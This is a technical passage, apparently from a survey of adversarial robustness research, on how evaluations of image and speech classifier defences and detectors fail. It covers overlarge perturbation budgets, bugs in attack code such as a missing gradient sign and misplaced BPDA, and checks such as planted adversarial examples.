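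Whether a given ε is too small depends on the system. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that attacks on convolutional networks for medical images succeeded 93.1% to 94.1% of the time at every budget from 2/255 to 32/255, so even the smallest was large enough. In *DRIFT* (2025), a defended classifier kept 76.1% accuracy at 2/255 and 58.6% at 20/255 against PGD that ignored the defence. The paper describes these figures as upper bounds on robustness.

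Two 2019 papers propose rules for choosing a budget. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* uses a range that starts at the largest ε for which an adversarially trained model is almost as accurate as it is without an attack. The range ends at the smallest ε that either reduces such a model's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* instead picks an L∞ budget for each model so that the best attack leaves about 50% accuracy. This works well for comparing attacks, because no results are stuck near 0% or 100%, but it cannot rank defences by accuracy because each faces a different budget.

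### What an attacker can do with half the pixel range

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the L∞ budget is 0.5. The attacker can then turn every test image into the same uniform grey picture by setting every pixel value to 0.5, because no value starts more than 0.5 away from that. A deterministic classifier gives this picture a single label, which is correct for a tenth of the images in a balanced ten-class test set. Its robust accuracy at this budget therefore cannot exceed about 10%.

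Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated a defence that combined several networks using error-correcting codes. Its designers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a budget large enough to turn every image grey. They took the downward slope of their accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but their attack had done worse than turning every image grey would have. The cause was a numerically unstable series of logarithms and exponentials. By removing it and using a stronger attack, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 to below 5%, compared with the 57% originally reported.

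The grey picture does not settle the matter for a system with a detector, because the detector can reject it, and rejecting an attacked image counts as a success. What the budget does imply is that the attacker can reach the halfway blend of any two images x and z,

(x + z) / 2

since this blend is within 0.5 of both. If x shows a truck and z a ship, any label the system accepts for the blend is wrong for at least one of them. A perfectly robust system would therefore have to reject every such blend. This is a demanding requirement, but not an impossible one, because a blend of two pictures usually looks odd.

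At ε = 1, the attacker can replace the photograph of a truck with an ordinary photograph of a ship that the detector accepts. The true robust accuracy is therefore zero as long as the system accepts images in at least two classes. If an experiment at this budget reports a higher accuracy, its attack failed to find adversarial images that must exist.

When an attack at ε = 1 replaces an image with a picture of a ship, the system is right to label it "ship". This counts as an error only because the scoring rule still uses the original image's label. Smaller budgets can also be too large. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence based on a sparse Fourier transform that was reported to have over 75% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who could change 55 pixels. Changing 25 is enough to make people read a different digit. In their re-evaluation, the attack needed to change a median of only 14.8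 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

### The generative classifier at large budgets

Li and colleagues tested their classifiers on MNIST at budgets up to 0.5. The table shows PGD results for the version they found most robust, which Tramèr and colleagues later attacked. The last column combines the previous two to give the share of all images for which the system would accept a wrong label.

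| ε | Classifier's accuracy | Successful attacks caught by the detector | Wrong label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.1% | 33.7% | 9.9% |
| 0.2 | 57.4% | 50.3% | 21.2% |
| 0.3 | 32.5% | 84.4% | 10.5% |
| 0.4 | 19.3% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 11.6% | 100% | 0% |

The true failure rate at a budget of 0.5 is at least 21.2%, not the zero shown in the last column, because an attacker with that budget can still submit the images made with a budget of 0.2. The measured rate falls as the budget grows because PGD did not account for the detector and used as much of the budget as it could, which made its images easy to detect. Li and colleagues noted that detection was to be expected from 0.3 upwards, since the distortion was already obvious.

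The results also varied widely between attacks. At ε = 0.5, the classifier kept 27.2% accuracy against FGSM, 11.6% against PGD and 0.5% against MIM, a version of PGD with momentum. The FGSM figure is well above the accuracy the classifier would have on the grey picture. PGD and MIM took 40 steps of 0.01, so neither could move a pixel value more than 0.4 from its starting point. For five of the eight networks in the MNIST experiments, the MIM results at 0.4 and 0.5 are identical, which suggests that the attack never used the last part of its budget.

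Tramèr and colleagues considered it a warning sign that standard attacks had not reduced accuracy to 0% at budgets as large as 0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is about three times the usual one but far too small to turn every image a uniform grey, so accuracy above 0% there is suspicious but not impossible.

The designers had also attacked the classifier and detector together, using a weighted sum on MNIST with ε = 0.2. As they raised the detector's weight from 0.1 to 10, the detection rate fell from 69.9% to 11.5%, but the classifier's accuracy rose from 44.6% to 90.5%. They concluded that the attack could not fool both at once. However, at a weight of 1, the classifier mislabelled 28.8% of the images and the detector caught 22.4% of those, so about 22% of the images fooled both.

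For the re-evaluation, Tramèr and colleagues used budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and tested a different detector, which rejects unusual class probabilities. Trying thousands of random changes brought the MNIST classifier's accuracy below 50%, partly because the classifier makes random choices and mislabelled even an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. They then found that only one of the four terms in the classifier's score mattered much. Attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both datasets, and the detector caught 20% of the MNIST attacks and 10% of the CIFAR-10 attacks.

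On CIFAR-10, the attack matched the internal features of a clean image from another class. It fooled the classifier and detector together 99% of the time when it matched the model's decoded logits, and 100% of the time when it matched the features that the classifier takes as input. It needed less than a third of the perturbation budget at which the original attacks had fallen short. On MNIST, each adversarial image succeeded about 90% of the time, and every time once the researchers held the random choices constant.

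### An unlimited attack that failed on speech

A detector for speech recognition passed an even more lenient test, in which the attacker could change the recording without limit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, observed that a recogniser normally transcribes the first half of a recording much the same with or without the rest. One clean recording produced "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half alone produced "then good bye said the raps". An adversarial recording produced "hey google", but its first half produced "he is". The detector compares the two transcriptions and rejects the recording if they differ greatly. Its AUC was 0.930 on one dataset and 0.936 on another.

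Yang and colleagues then tried several attacks that took the detector into account. One altered only the first part of the recording and succeeded on 2% of 50 samples, which is a single recording. Another attacked the two parts separately and joined them, and failed completely. A third used a combined loss:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · ( ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ((x + δ)ₖ, tₖ) )

Here δ is the change, t is the phrase the attacker wants, and the subscript k marks the opening part of the recording or phrase. This attack reduced the detector's AUC to 0.607 when attacker and defender both used the first half. When both chose the length of the opening part at random, the AUC was about 0.87, and the designers concluded that the detector resisted adaptive attacks.

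The loss penalises large changes but does not forbid them. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change could replace the recording with a clean one of somebody saying the target phrase, which the detector would treat like any other clean speech. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise in their guidelines that an unbounded attack should always reach 100% success, and that anything less means the researcher has applied it incorrectly. For the same reason, Tramèr and colleagues were confident that the original evaluation contained an error, but they could not identify it because the designers had not released the attack code.

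They implemented nearly the same combined loss, but aimed it at openings of a quarter, a half and three quarters of the recording at once. Each time the attack succeeded, they lowered the perturbation limit and continued. The attack produced the target phrase and evaded the detector every time, even when the detector chose the length at random.

Because the attack had no fixed distortion limit, the important result is how much the detector increased the distortion. The median L∞ distortion rose from 41 without the detector to 46 with it, on a scale of 65,536 possible values. This 12% increase makes the loudest point of the added noise about one decibel louder. The detector made the attack only slightly harder, although the attack had seemed nearly impossible in the original tests.

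### Does an attack count if people can see it?

A detector's designer may argue that an attack is no longer adversarial if it succeeds only by changing the image a lot. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) makes this argument for a detector that examines sequences of queries instead of single images. An attacker without access to a model's internals usually has to submit thousands of similar images and learn from the model's answers. The detector looks for groups of similar queries, then checks whether the model's confidence drifts over each group as it would during an attack. It caught between 98% and 100% of attack queries in the main tests, with average false positive rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet.

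They also tested the first stage against OARS, an adaptive attack that finds how much random noise makes its queries look unrelated. For one attack on CIFAR-10, OARS settled on noise of up to ±13.7 per pixel value, compared with ±6.5 against Blacklight, an earlier detector. On ImageNet the figures were ±17.9 and ±8.1. If these are on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the noise used against the first stage is about twice the customary budget of 8.

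Lee and colleagues report a success rate of 0% within 50,000 queries, but write in their discussion that OARS does generate adversarial examples, with so much noise that it "defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack". Both can be true if the attacks caused misclassification but exceeded the distance limit. They define success by a fixed ε but never give its value, so readers cannot tell how close the attacks came to meeting it.

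The missing number matters especially for the two attacks in this test. *BlackboxBench* (2023) explains that attacks of this type start from an image that the classifier already mislabels and gradually bring it closer to the original. Their success rate therefore depends entirely on how close the image must get. The distance reached after a given number of queries would be more informative than the success rate.

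The limit on queries may also have been too tight. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, one attack needed an average of 41,073 queries when it succeeded. A detector that raised this average by 22% would push it past 50,000. On CIFAR-10, the success rate against Blacklight was also 0%, so those results show no advantage for the new detector. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out a successful attack with more queries.

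The argument for limiting perturbation size has some merit. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) points out that an unconstrained attack can change what an image means, and therefore limits both the relative size of the change and the number of queries. But *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* deliberately includes visible changes, because real attackers may not need to hide them. For instance, someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter only needs people to recognise the picture afterwards. Whether visible noise defeats the purpose of an attack depends on who will see the image. A designer who wants to exclude visible noise should state the limit before running the attack.

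### Success within a budget, or average distortion

Researchers can report how many attacks succeed within a fixed distortion budget or how much distortion attacks need to succeed. A fixed budget suits a claim such as "robust up to 8/255", but it can hide or exaggerate a detector's effect. If the budget is large, every attack may succeed with or without the detector, which would hide an increase in the distortion needed, such as the fivefold increase that the dropout detector caused on CIFAR-10. For the speech detector, a budget of 43 would fall between the median distortions with and without the detector. At least half of the attacks would succeed without the detector and at most half with it, although the medians differ by only 12%.

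Average distortion does not depend on a cut-off, and Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median for unbounded attacks. But if some attacks fail, the researcher has to decide what distance to record for them. Li and colleagues used the largest tested budget plus 0.1, which came to 0.3 in their test on airplanes and frogs. For their most robust classifier, PGD failed on up to 52.8% of the images, so as much as 0.16 of the reported mean of 0.20 came from this chosen value. A median is less sensitive to the choice as long as more than half of the attacks succeed.

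The measured distortion also depends on the attack. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* reports a median L2 distance of 1.15 for its own attack and 3.24 for C&W on the same adversarially trained MNIST network. A researcher who used only C&W would have overestimated the change needed to fool the network by a factor of almost three.

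## Bugs in the evaluation code

An attack with a suitable loss and a sensible budget can still fail because of a bug in its code. Readers may be unable to spot the bug, because it may be in a single line of code and the paper describes the attack only in outline. Bugs caused attacks to fail in the evaluations of a NeurIPS 2019 detector, whose designers left a standard operation out of PGD, and of Sabre, a defence presented at IEEE S&P 2024.

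### Two tests that pull in opposite directions

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu et al., 2019) proposes a detector that checks each input for two properties of natural images. Random noise rarely changes a natural image's label, but a gradient attack can change it within a few steps. Wrong labels are therefore close by, but in so few directions that random noise almost never reaches them.

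The noise test adds random noise η to the input and measures how much the class probabilities P change:

Δ(x) = ‖P(x) − P(x + η)‖₁

Δ is the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. The step test runs a gradient attack on the input and counts the steps until the label changes, once to a chosen class and once to any other class. The detector rejects the input if Δ or either count is above its threshold.

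The noise test catches ordinary adversarial images, which lie just past a class boundary. An attacker can evade it by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class, but then an attack needs many steps to move the image back out, and the step test catches it. Tramèr and colleagues noted that combining the two tests would have stopped the attack that broke an earlier defence based on noise alone.

### A loss with four terms

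To evade both tests at once, Yu and colleagues minimised

λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

- L₁ moves the class probabilities towards those of the clean image, but with the values for the true class and the target class swapped. The wrong label then gets an ordinary level of confidence.
- L₂ is the average of Δ over random noise, so lowering it helps the image pass the noise test.
- L₃ is low if a single gradient step towards any other class would change the label to that class.
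- L₄ is low if a single step away from the target class would change the label.

The last two terms stand in for the step counts, which are whole numbers and have no useful gradient. Yu and colleagues used BPDA to approximate the gradients of these terms. They set λ to 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, so that the attack nearly always fooled the classifier.

The L∞ budget was 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. The table gives the lowest detection rate across six attack settings, which combined two loss functions with three learning rates.

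| Dataset | Detection at 20% false positives | Detection at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 49% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.4% | 18.7% |

These rates are modest, but feature squeezing caught almost none of the ImageNet attacks that targeted it. Yu and colleagues did not claim their detector was impossible to evade. They also advised against using it on data like CIFAR-10, where natural images have the two properties less strongly.

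They also replaced BPDA with exact gradients, which gave similar results, and ran a gradient-free attack, which also had little success. They plotted the loss terms during the main ImageNet attack and found that L₂ returned to its low starting value while L₃ stayed high. From this they concluded that an attacker could not pass both tests at once.

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any attack could minimise all four terms together, and suspected that L₁ would dominate and the other three would have no effect. The plot suggests that L₂ had some effect. The high value of L₃ shows that this attack found no image that passes both tests, but such an image may still exist.

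One result should have raised doubts about the attack. At a 20% false positive rate, the detector caught at least 99.4% of the images made with the cross-entropy loss when any wrong label counted as success, but the lowest rate was 49% when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. An attacker who will accept any wrong label could submit the images from the harder, targeted attack, so the true detection rate for untargeted attacks cannot be higher than for targeted ones. Yu and colleagues instead took the higher rate as a sign that their main attack "could be the optimal first-order attack algorithm against our detector".

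### The missing sign

Tramèr and colleagues noticed a different oddity. At a budget of 0.1, attacks with the cross-entropy loss succeeded 8.5% of the time, while attacks with the margin loss, which is the difference between two logits, succeeded more than 32% of the time. These two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other. (The figures match Yu and colleagues' ImageNet results at a 10% false positive rate for an attacker unaware of the detector, which caught 91.5% and 67.8% of the images.)

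The gap led them to read the code by Yu and colleagues, who had written their own attack instead of calling one from a library such as Foolbox or CleverHans. Standard L∞ PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, but theirs used the gradient itself without normalizing it.

This matters because the size of the cross-entropy gradient varies widely. Tramèr and colleagues put it at 10⁻⁵ or less when the classifier is confident, and at up to 1 when the top two classes are nearly tied. The gradient of the margin loss usually varies by no more than a factor of ten.

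Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the predicted class's logit is 12 higher than the other's. The predicted class then has a probability of 0.999994, and the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit difference has a magnitude of about 0.000006. If the logits were equal, the magnitude would be 0.5, about 80,000 times as large. The slope of the margin loss has a magnitude of 1 in both cases.

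Suppose that changing one pixel value changes the lead by the same amount. With a step size of 0.2, an attack that uses the raw cross-entropy gradient moves the pixel value by about 0.0000012 per step, or 0.0012 after 1,000 steps. An attack that uses the gradient's sign, with a step size of 0.005, moves it by 0.03 in six steps.

A targeted attack can slow down in the same way once the classifier becomes confident in the wrong label. The image then stays close to the boundary, where the noise test can catch it. With the margin loss, the attack keeps moving the image away from the boundary. Yu and colleagues had themselves observed that this loss moved images much further into the wrong class.

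This explanation of the gap may be incomplete. Yu and colleagues wrote that they ran all their attacks with Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradient. Adam should offset much of the difference between the two losses, although it does not make the attack identical to standard PGD.

The detector's step test also runs PGD, and it left out the sign of the gradient too. The test counts steps to estimate how far the image is from another class. When every step has the same size, more steps roughly mean a greater distance. Without the sign, the count also depends on the size of the gradient, so an image classified with high confidence can seem far from a boundary that is close.

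The step test's settings on ImageNet show the effect. Yu and colleagues used a step size of 0.005 and at most 200 steps to reach a chosen class. They needed a step size of 0.2 and up to 1,000 steps to reach any other class, which they attributed to extremely confident predictions. Both cases limited the total change to 0.03, so a single step of 0.2 would have gone well past the limit if the code had used the sign of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, they found the test for reaching any other class ineffective because clean images took too many steps.

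Yu and colleagues told Tramèr's team that they had left out the sign on purpose. Their paper partly supports this, since it describes PGD as minimising the cross-entropy loss and clipping the image after each step, without mentioning a sign. The omission was therefore a poor design choice rather than an accident, but it affected the evaluation much as an accident would have, because readers who saw "PGD" would have assumed the standard attack.

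### A search along a line

The detector relied on the assumption that no adversarial image is both stable under noise and close to another class, so Tramèr and colleagues searched directly for such an image instead of trying to repair the four-term loss.

They started with a clean image x and ran 100 steps of PGD, with the sign, to get a confident adversarial image x′. They then considered the blends of the two:

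x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

The blend is the clean image x at α = 0 and the adversarial image x′ at α = 1. Every blend stays within the budget because its distance from x is α times the distance of x′ from x. Images near x′ are stable under noise but too far from the boundary, while images just past the boundary are unstable. The hope was that some blend in between would pass both tests.

Their first version tried 1,000 values of α for each image. It took several minutes per image, because the detector runs its own attack on every candidate, and it sometimes missed a usable value that a finer search would have found. They replaced it with a binary search, which halves the range after each test:

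- If the image passes the noise test but fails the step test, it is too far into the wrong class, so the search moves towards the clean image.
- If it fails the noise test but passes the step test, it is too close to the boundary, so the search moves towards x′.
- If it fails both, the search starts again with a new x′.
- If it passes both, the attack has succeeded.

The search also has to check that the label is wrong, because most clean images pass both tests. (The printed update rule moves α the wrong way in the first two cases, so the list follows the explanation in words.)

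In an invented example, the label is wrong when α is above 0.2, the image passes the noise test from 0.3 upwards, and it passes the step test up to 0.42. The search needs only three attempts:

| α | Label | Noise test | Step test | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Wrong | Passes | Fails | Towards the clean image |
| 0.25 | Wrong | Fails | Passes | Towards x′ |
| 0.375 | Wrong | Passes | Passes | Stop: success |

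The attack does not need the detector's gradients or any weighting of loss terms. Under the original threat model, it reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images. Images that pass both tests therefore exist for almost every input, which contradicts the main assumption behind the detector.

The result does not show how much of the original robustness came from the missing sign, because the new attack changed the whole method and Tramèr and colleagues did not report a run of the four-term loss with the sign restored. They also thought the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD in its step test, but left that as an open question. The missing sign may have weakened both the attack and the detector.

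### Sabre

The effect of a coding error is easier to isolate in *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024), because the first two corrections each changed a single line. *Sabre* proposed filtering and reconstructing each image to remove adversarial noise before a classifier labels it. The method is not a detector and does not reject inputs.

Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed out a warning sign in the paper's own results. The paper reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.5, but an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same grey, which limits accuracy to about 10%.

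In another experiment, accuracy was 83% on clean images and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras explained that Sabre removes noise from its inputs, which improves accuracy. This might be true of the images they tested, but it does not make the result valid. As Carlini observed, an attack that does nothing would have been stronger, since the unchanged clean images cause errors 17% of the time, compared with 6% for the attack in the paper.

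Carlini found a bug in the gradient code used to evaluate Sabre. The code applied BPDA to Sabre's filtering step, although that step already had a usable gradient. When he removed the BPDA wrapper, a one-line change, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

An invented example shows how an unnecessary approximation can stop an attack. A filter replaces two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, with their average, a. The attacker wants to raise the classifier's score, which is 3 times the first filtered value minus 2 times the second. Since both filtered values equal a, the score is 3a − 2a = a.

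Suppose BPDA treats the filter as if it left the image unchanged. It then computes the gradient as (3, −2), so PGD raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount, and neither the average nor the score changes. The real gradient is (0.5, 0.5), so PGD should raise both values, and each step would then raise the score. The attack with the wrong gradient makes no progress even though the filter offers little protection.

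### The later versions of Sabre

When Carlini reported the error, Diallo and Patras replied that their first code release had been incomplete. They published a new version that added a component the paper had not described. Carlini accepted that released code can contain mistakes, especially after being tidied for publication, but objected that the new version changed the defence.

The new component rounds the pixel values. Judging from the code, the number of decimal places it keeps depends on a setting called "eps", presumably the perturbation budget. At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, it keeps no decimal places, so every value becomes 0 or 1. This could provide real protection for digits that are almost entirely black and white, because a black pixel raised to 0.3 is rounded back to 0.

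At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the formula gives one decimal place. An attacker can then change a pixel value from 0.44 to 0.46, which changes the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 63% of them are close enough to a rounding threshold for this to work, so rounding often enlarges a small change.

Carlini broke this version by changing one more line. The attack had tried to use the gradient of the rounding step itself, and he applied BPDA there instead, where it was needed. The error in the first version had been using BPDA where it was harmful. Both corrections changed only the gradients available to the attack. The defence still gave every image the same label as before, so neither correction weakened it.

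Diallo and Patras said they left the rounding out of the paper because space was limited and it was not fundamental to their method. Carlini replied that the paper should have described the rounding if the defence needed it to be secure, and that otherwise the first attack had already broken the defence. This is a strong objection to the paper's claims, though it does not rule out a later version that works.

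After the second attack, Diallo and Patras said that the code needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. By Carlini's account, he emailed them six times over six weeks and asked the conference's programme chairs for help, but received neither the code nor a description of the adjustment. He published his findings on 6 May 2024. In late May, Diallo and Patras sent him a much more extensive revision, which the paper again did not document. Carlini broke it by disabling one line.

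### Custom code and reference code

Both evaluations used code that the designers had written or adapted themselves, and both produced results that the designers did not adequately explain. Yu and colleagues could have compared their attack with a library's PGD, using the same loss, budget and number of steps. A large difference in the results would have pointed to the missing sign.

The same comparison would probably not have revealed the bug in Sabre's evaluation. The BPDA wrapper was in the code for the defended model, so a correctly written PGD from any library would have received the same misleading gradients. An attack that uses no gradients would have been a better comparison. On MNIST at a budget of 0.5, even testing with the plain grey picture would have shown that the reported accuracy was wrong.

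Library code can also be wrong. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reported on a benchmark of 102 attacks on nine networks. Every attack gets the same limit on how often it can query the network or compute gradients. For each network, the benchmark takes the best result from any attack at each perturbation budget. An attack's optimality score is 100% if it matches these best results at every budget.

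APGD, a version of the PGD attack that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library, AdvLib, and 26% in another, ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the choice of loss or the number of restarts. They also found library attacks that crashed under certain conditions or mishandled class labels. A researcher who compared custom code only with the weaker implementation of APGD might have found that the results agreed well even though both attacks were poor.

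Researchers who break defences also make coding errors. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, reported an attack that reduced the accuracy of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence to nearly zero. The defence combines predictions from many layers of one network and does not reject inputs. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had far exceeded its stated L∞ budget of 8/255.

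The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. The code limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The distance from the original could therefore grow by up to 8/255 per round, reaching as much as 160/255. Fort measured about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. Zhang and Tramèr promptly acknowledged the mistake.

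With the budget enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. He tested a considerably stronger version of his defence than Zhang and colleagues had attacked, so this result does not show how the version they attacked would have done within the budget. Measuring the distance between each finished image and its original would have exposed the error before publication.

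## Checks that reveal a failed evaluation

Showing that a detector's evaluation was too weak can take much less work than breaking the detector, which usually requires a new attack and a good understanding of how the detector works. Some checks need only the numbers in the paper, and others involve rerunning the designers' own attack in a setting where it should succeed.

### Comparisons that must hold

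An attacker with more knowledge, a larger budget or more time can always copy a weaker attacker. If the stronger attacker does worse in an experiment, the researchers used a poor attack. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues recommend several comparisons based on this reasoning:

- An adaptive attack should succeed at least as often as an oblivious one, because an attacker who knows about the detector can still submit images made without regard to it.
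- A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box attack, which uses only the system's outputs. An attacker who has the parameters is free to ignore them.
- A larger budget should not help the defender, because every image within the smaller budget is also within the larger one.
- More steps should not help the defender, because the attack can keep the best image it has found so far. PGD should therefore do at least as well as the single-step FGSM.

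Some published results from earlier sections break these rules. The generative classifier by Li and colleagues appeared to do better at a budget of 0.5 than at 0.2, and Sabre's reported accuracy was higher under attack than on clean images.

A reader can partly correct such a result by using the lowest accuracy under any permitted attack. A better correction combines the attacks image by image and counts an image as robust only if every attack failed on it. Suppose a gradient-based attack succeeds on 40 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack on 30. The gradient-based attack succeeds more often, as expected. But if it failed on 20 of the 30 images where the gradient-free attack succeeded, the two attacks together succeed on 60 images, and robust accuracy is at most 40%, not the 60% measured with the gradient-based attack alone. Those 20 images are also strong evidence of gradient masking,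 which the two totals alone would not reveal.

Figures for the classifier and the detector must also be compatible. *A Few Large Shifts* gives the arithmetic for attacked images. If the classifier labels a share R of them correctly and the detector rejects a share T, the share on which the system avoids an accepted wrong answer must lie between

max(R, T) and min(1, R + T)

With R = 40% and T = 50%, the probability that at least one of the two events occurs is between 50% and 90%. It is T + (1 − T)R = 70% if the events are independent, but an attack that targets both components can make them far from independent. It is therefore better to measure this probability directly than to calculate it from R and T.

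*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) gives an example of a sound evaluation. Its classifier kept 48.7% accuracy against PGD with 5 steps, 43.7% with 10, 42.7% with 50 and 42.3% with 200, so the attack had almost stopped improving. Doubling the perturbation budget from 4 to 8 (presumably on the scale of 0 to 255) lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, and at 16 the attack always succeeded.

An evaluation can pass these comparisons and still be weak. In *DRIFT*, accuracy under an oblivious PGD attack fell steadily from 76.7% to 69.3% as the L2 budget rose from 0.5 to 3.0. This is the expected trend, but the attack did not account for the defence at any budget. An attack with an inconsistent loss can also converge well to the wrong goal. Gradient-free attacks are useful for exposing gradient masking, but they did poorly against randomised models when Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidelines.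 Their failure against a detector that uses dropout would therefore be weak evidence.

Random search is the simplest comparison to run. The guidelines suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If random search succeeds where the main attack failed, something is wrong with the main attack. Evaluators can conclude little if random search finds nothing, because a gradient attack can find adversarial images that are far too rare to hit by chance.

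Carlini and colleagues described their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. They expected some completely ineffective defences to satisfy every item, and noted that some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, did not satisfy them all.

### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack finds no adversarial example, the researcher usually can't tell whether one exists. On a very small network, an exact solver can settle this. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) used one to find the nearest adversarial example for more than 2,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, then ran a pool of standard attacks on the same images. The closest adversarial examples the pool found were on average 4.1% farther away than the true nearest ones on MNIST and 2.2% farther on CIFAR-10. Standard attacks can therefore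 come very close to the best possible result on an ordinary classifier. But the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters and no detectors, and the experiment took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes an easier way to create a case with a known answer. The test modifies the defended classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then runs the designers' attack to see whether it finds one. Carlini and colleagues had already advised researchers to try new attacks on deliberately broken models. The new test builds the broken model from the defence itself, so the attack faces many of the same obstacles as it does against the original defence.

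The test keeps every layer of the classifier except the last. For each test image x, it works as follows:

1. Draw many random points well inside the budget and add x itself to them. Draw at least one further point x_b at distance exactly ε from x.
2. Run all these points through the remaining layers and record the activations.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that the inner points get label 0 and x_b gets label 1. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip the image.
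4. Attack the new classifier, starting from x, with the designers' original code and settings.

Since x has label 0 and x_b has label 1, x_b is an adversarial example within the budget. The attack succeeds on x if it finds x_b or any other point within the budget that has label 1. Its score is the share of test images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues required a score of at least 0.95.

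A high score means little if the task is too easy, so they also tried random points. If random search does about as well as the attack, the test doesn't measure the attack's strength. Adding inner points or moving the boundary between the two classes closer to x_b makes the task harder. In most of their experiments, they used 999 random inner points and a single planted point in a corner of the L∞ cube. They recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack fails the test if no version gives it both a nearly perfect score and a clear lead over random search.

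### The version for detectors

A detector requires two tests. In the regular test, the planted point x_b must also pass the detector, so the researcher leaves the detector unchanged and redraws x_b until the detector accepts it. The test also supplies accepted points with label 1 outside the budget, because some attacks copy the activations of a clean image and need such points as targets.

An attack that ignores the detector might still pass the regular test, because the detector's designers tuned it for the original classes and it may rarely reject anything in the new two-class task. The inverted test covers this possibility by reversing the detector's decision. It plants a point that the detector rejects, and the attack must find an image with the wrong label that the detector also rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both tests, but there is no reason to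 expect that of an attack that ignores it.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the tests to thirteen published defences. Three of these were detectors: the noise test from *The Odds are Odd*, the trapdoor defence, and ML-LOO, which uses measurements of how much each input feature contributes to the prediction. Eleven of the thirteen original evaluations failed, including those of all three detectors.

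Zimmermann and colleagues were the first to re-evaluate ML-LOO independently. Its original attack targeted only the classifier, and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. They wrote a PGD attack that fooled the classifier while matching the activations of a clean image. This attack scored 0.99 and reduced the system's robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%, so the test had correctly indicated that the defense could be broken.

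The planted-example test also revealed a failed evaluation of a classifier by Sarkar and colleagues. Their original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, which led Zimmermann and colleagues to a bug in the code. The attack ran while one type of layer was still updating its internal averages, so the network changed during the attack. With those averages frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack found the planted example every time, and the classifier's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

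Two weak evaluations passed the planted-task test. One used a sound attack but gave it the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so on images the classifier already mislabelled, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted task can't expose this error because its classifier labels every starting image correctly. In the other evaluation, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, which means the test was too easy.

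All thirteen original evaluations turned out to be weak, so the score of eleven out of thirteen measures only how often the test catches a bad evaluation. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the stronger attacks that had broken each defence, which gives some evidence of how often the test rejects a good evaluation. Four of these attacks failed the test too, including the attack by Bryniarski and colleagues on trapdoors. Zimmermann and colleagues took its imperfect score as a hint that a stronger attack exists. But Bryniarski and colleagues had reported success rates of up to 100% at the same budget and false positive rate, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The planted task may have been harder than the real one, which Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge can happen when a test is set too hard.

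### Monitoring the attack

The planted-example test measures whether an attack works but not why it fails. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, addressed the second problem by recording what a gradient-based attack does as it runs. They defined six alarms, each linked to a known kind of failure and a remedy:

| Failure | What sets off the alarm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
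| No gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unreliable gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Averaging, as in EOT |
| Discarded success | The final image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image |
| Stopped too early | The loss is still improving in the last 10 steps | More steps or larger steps |
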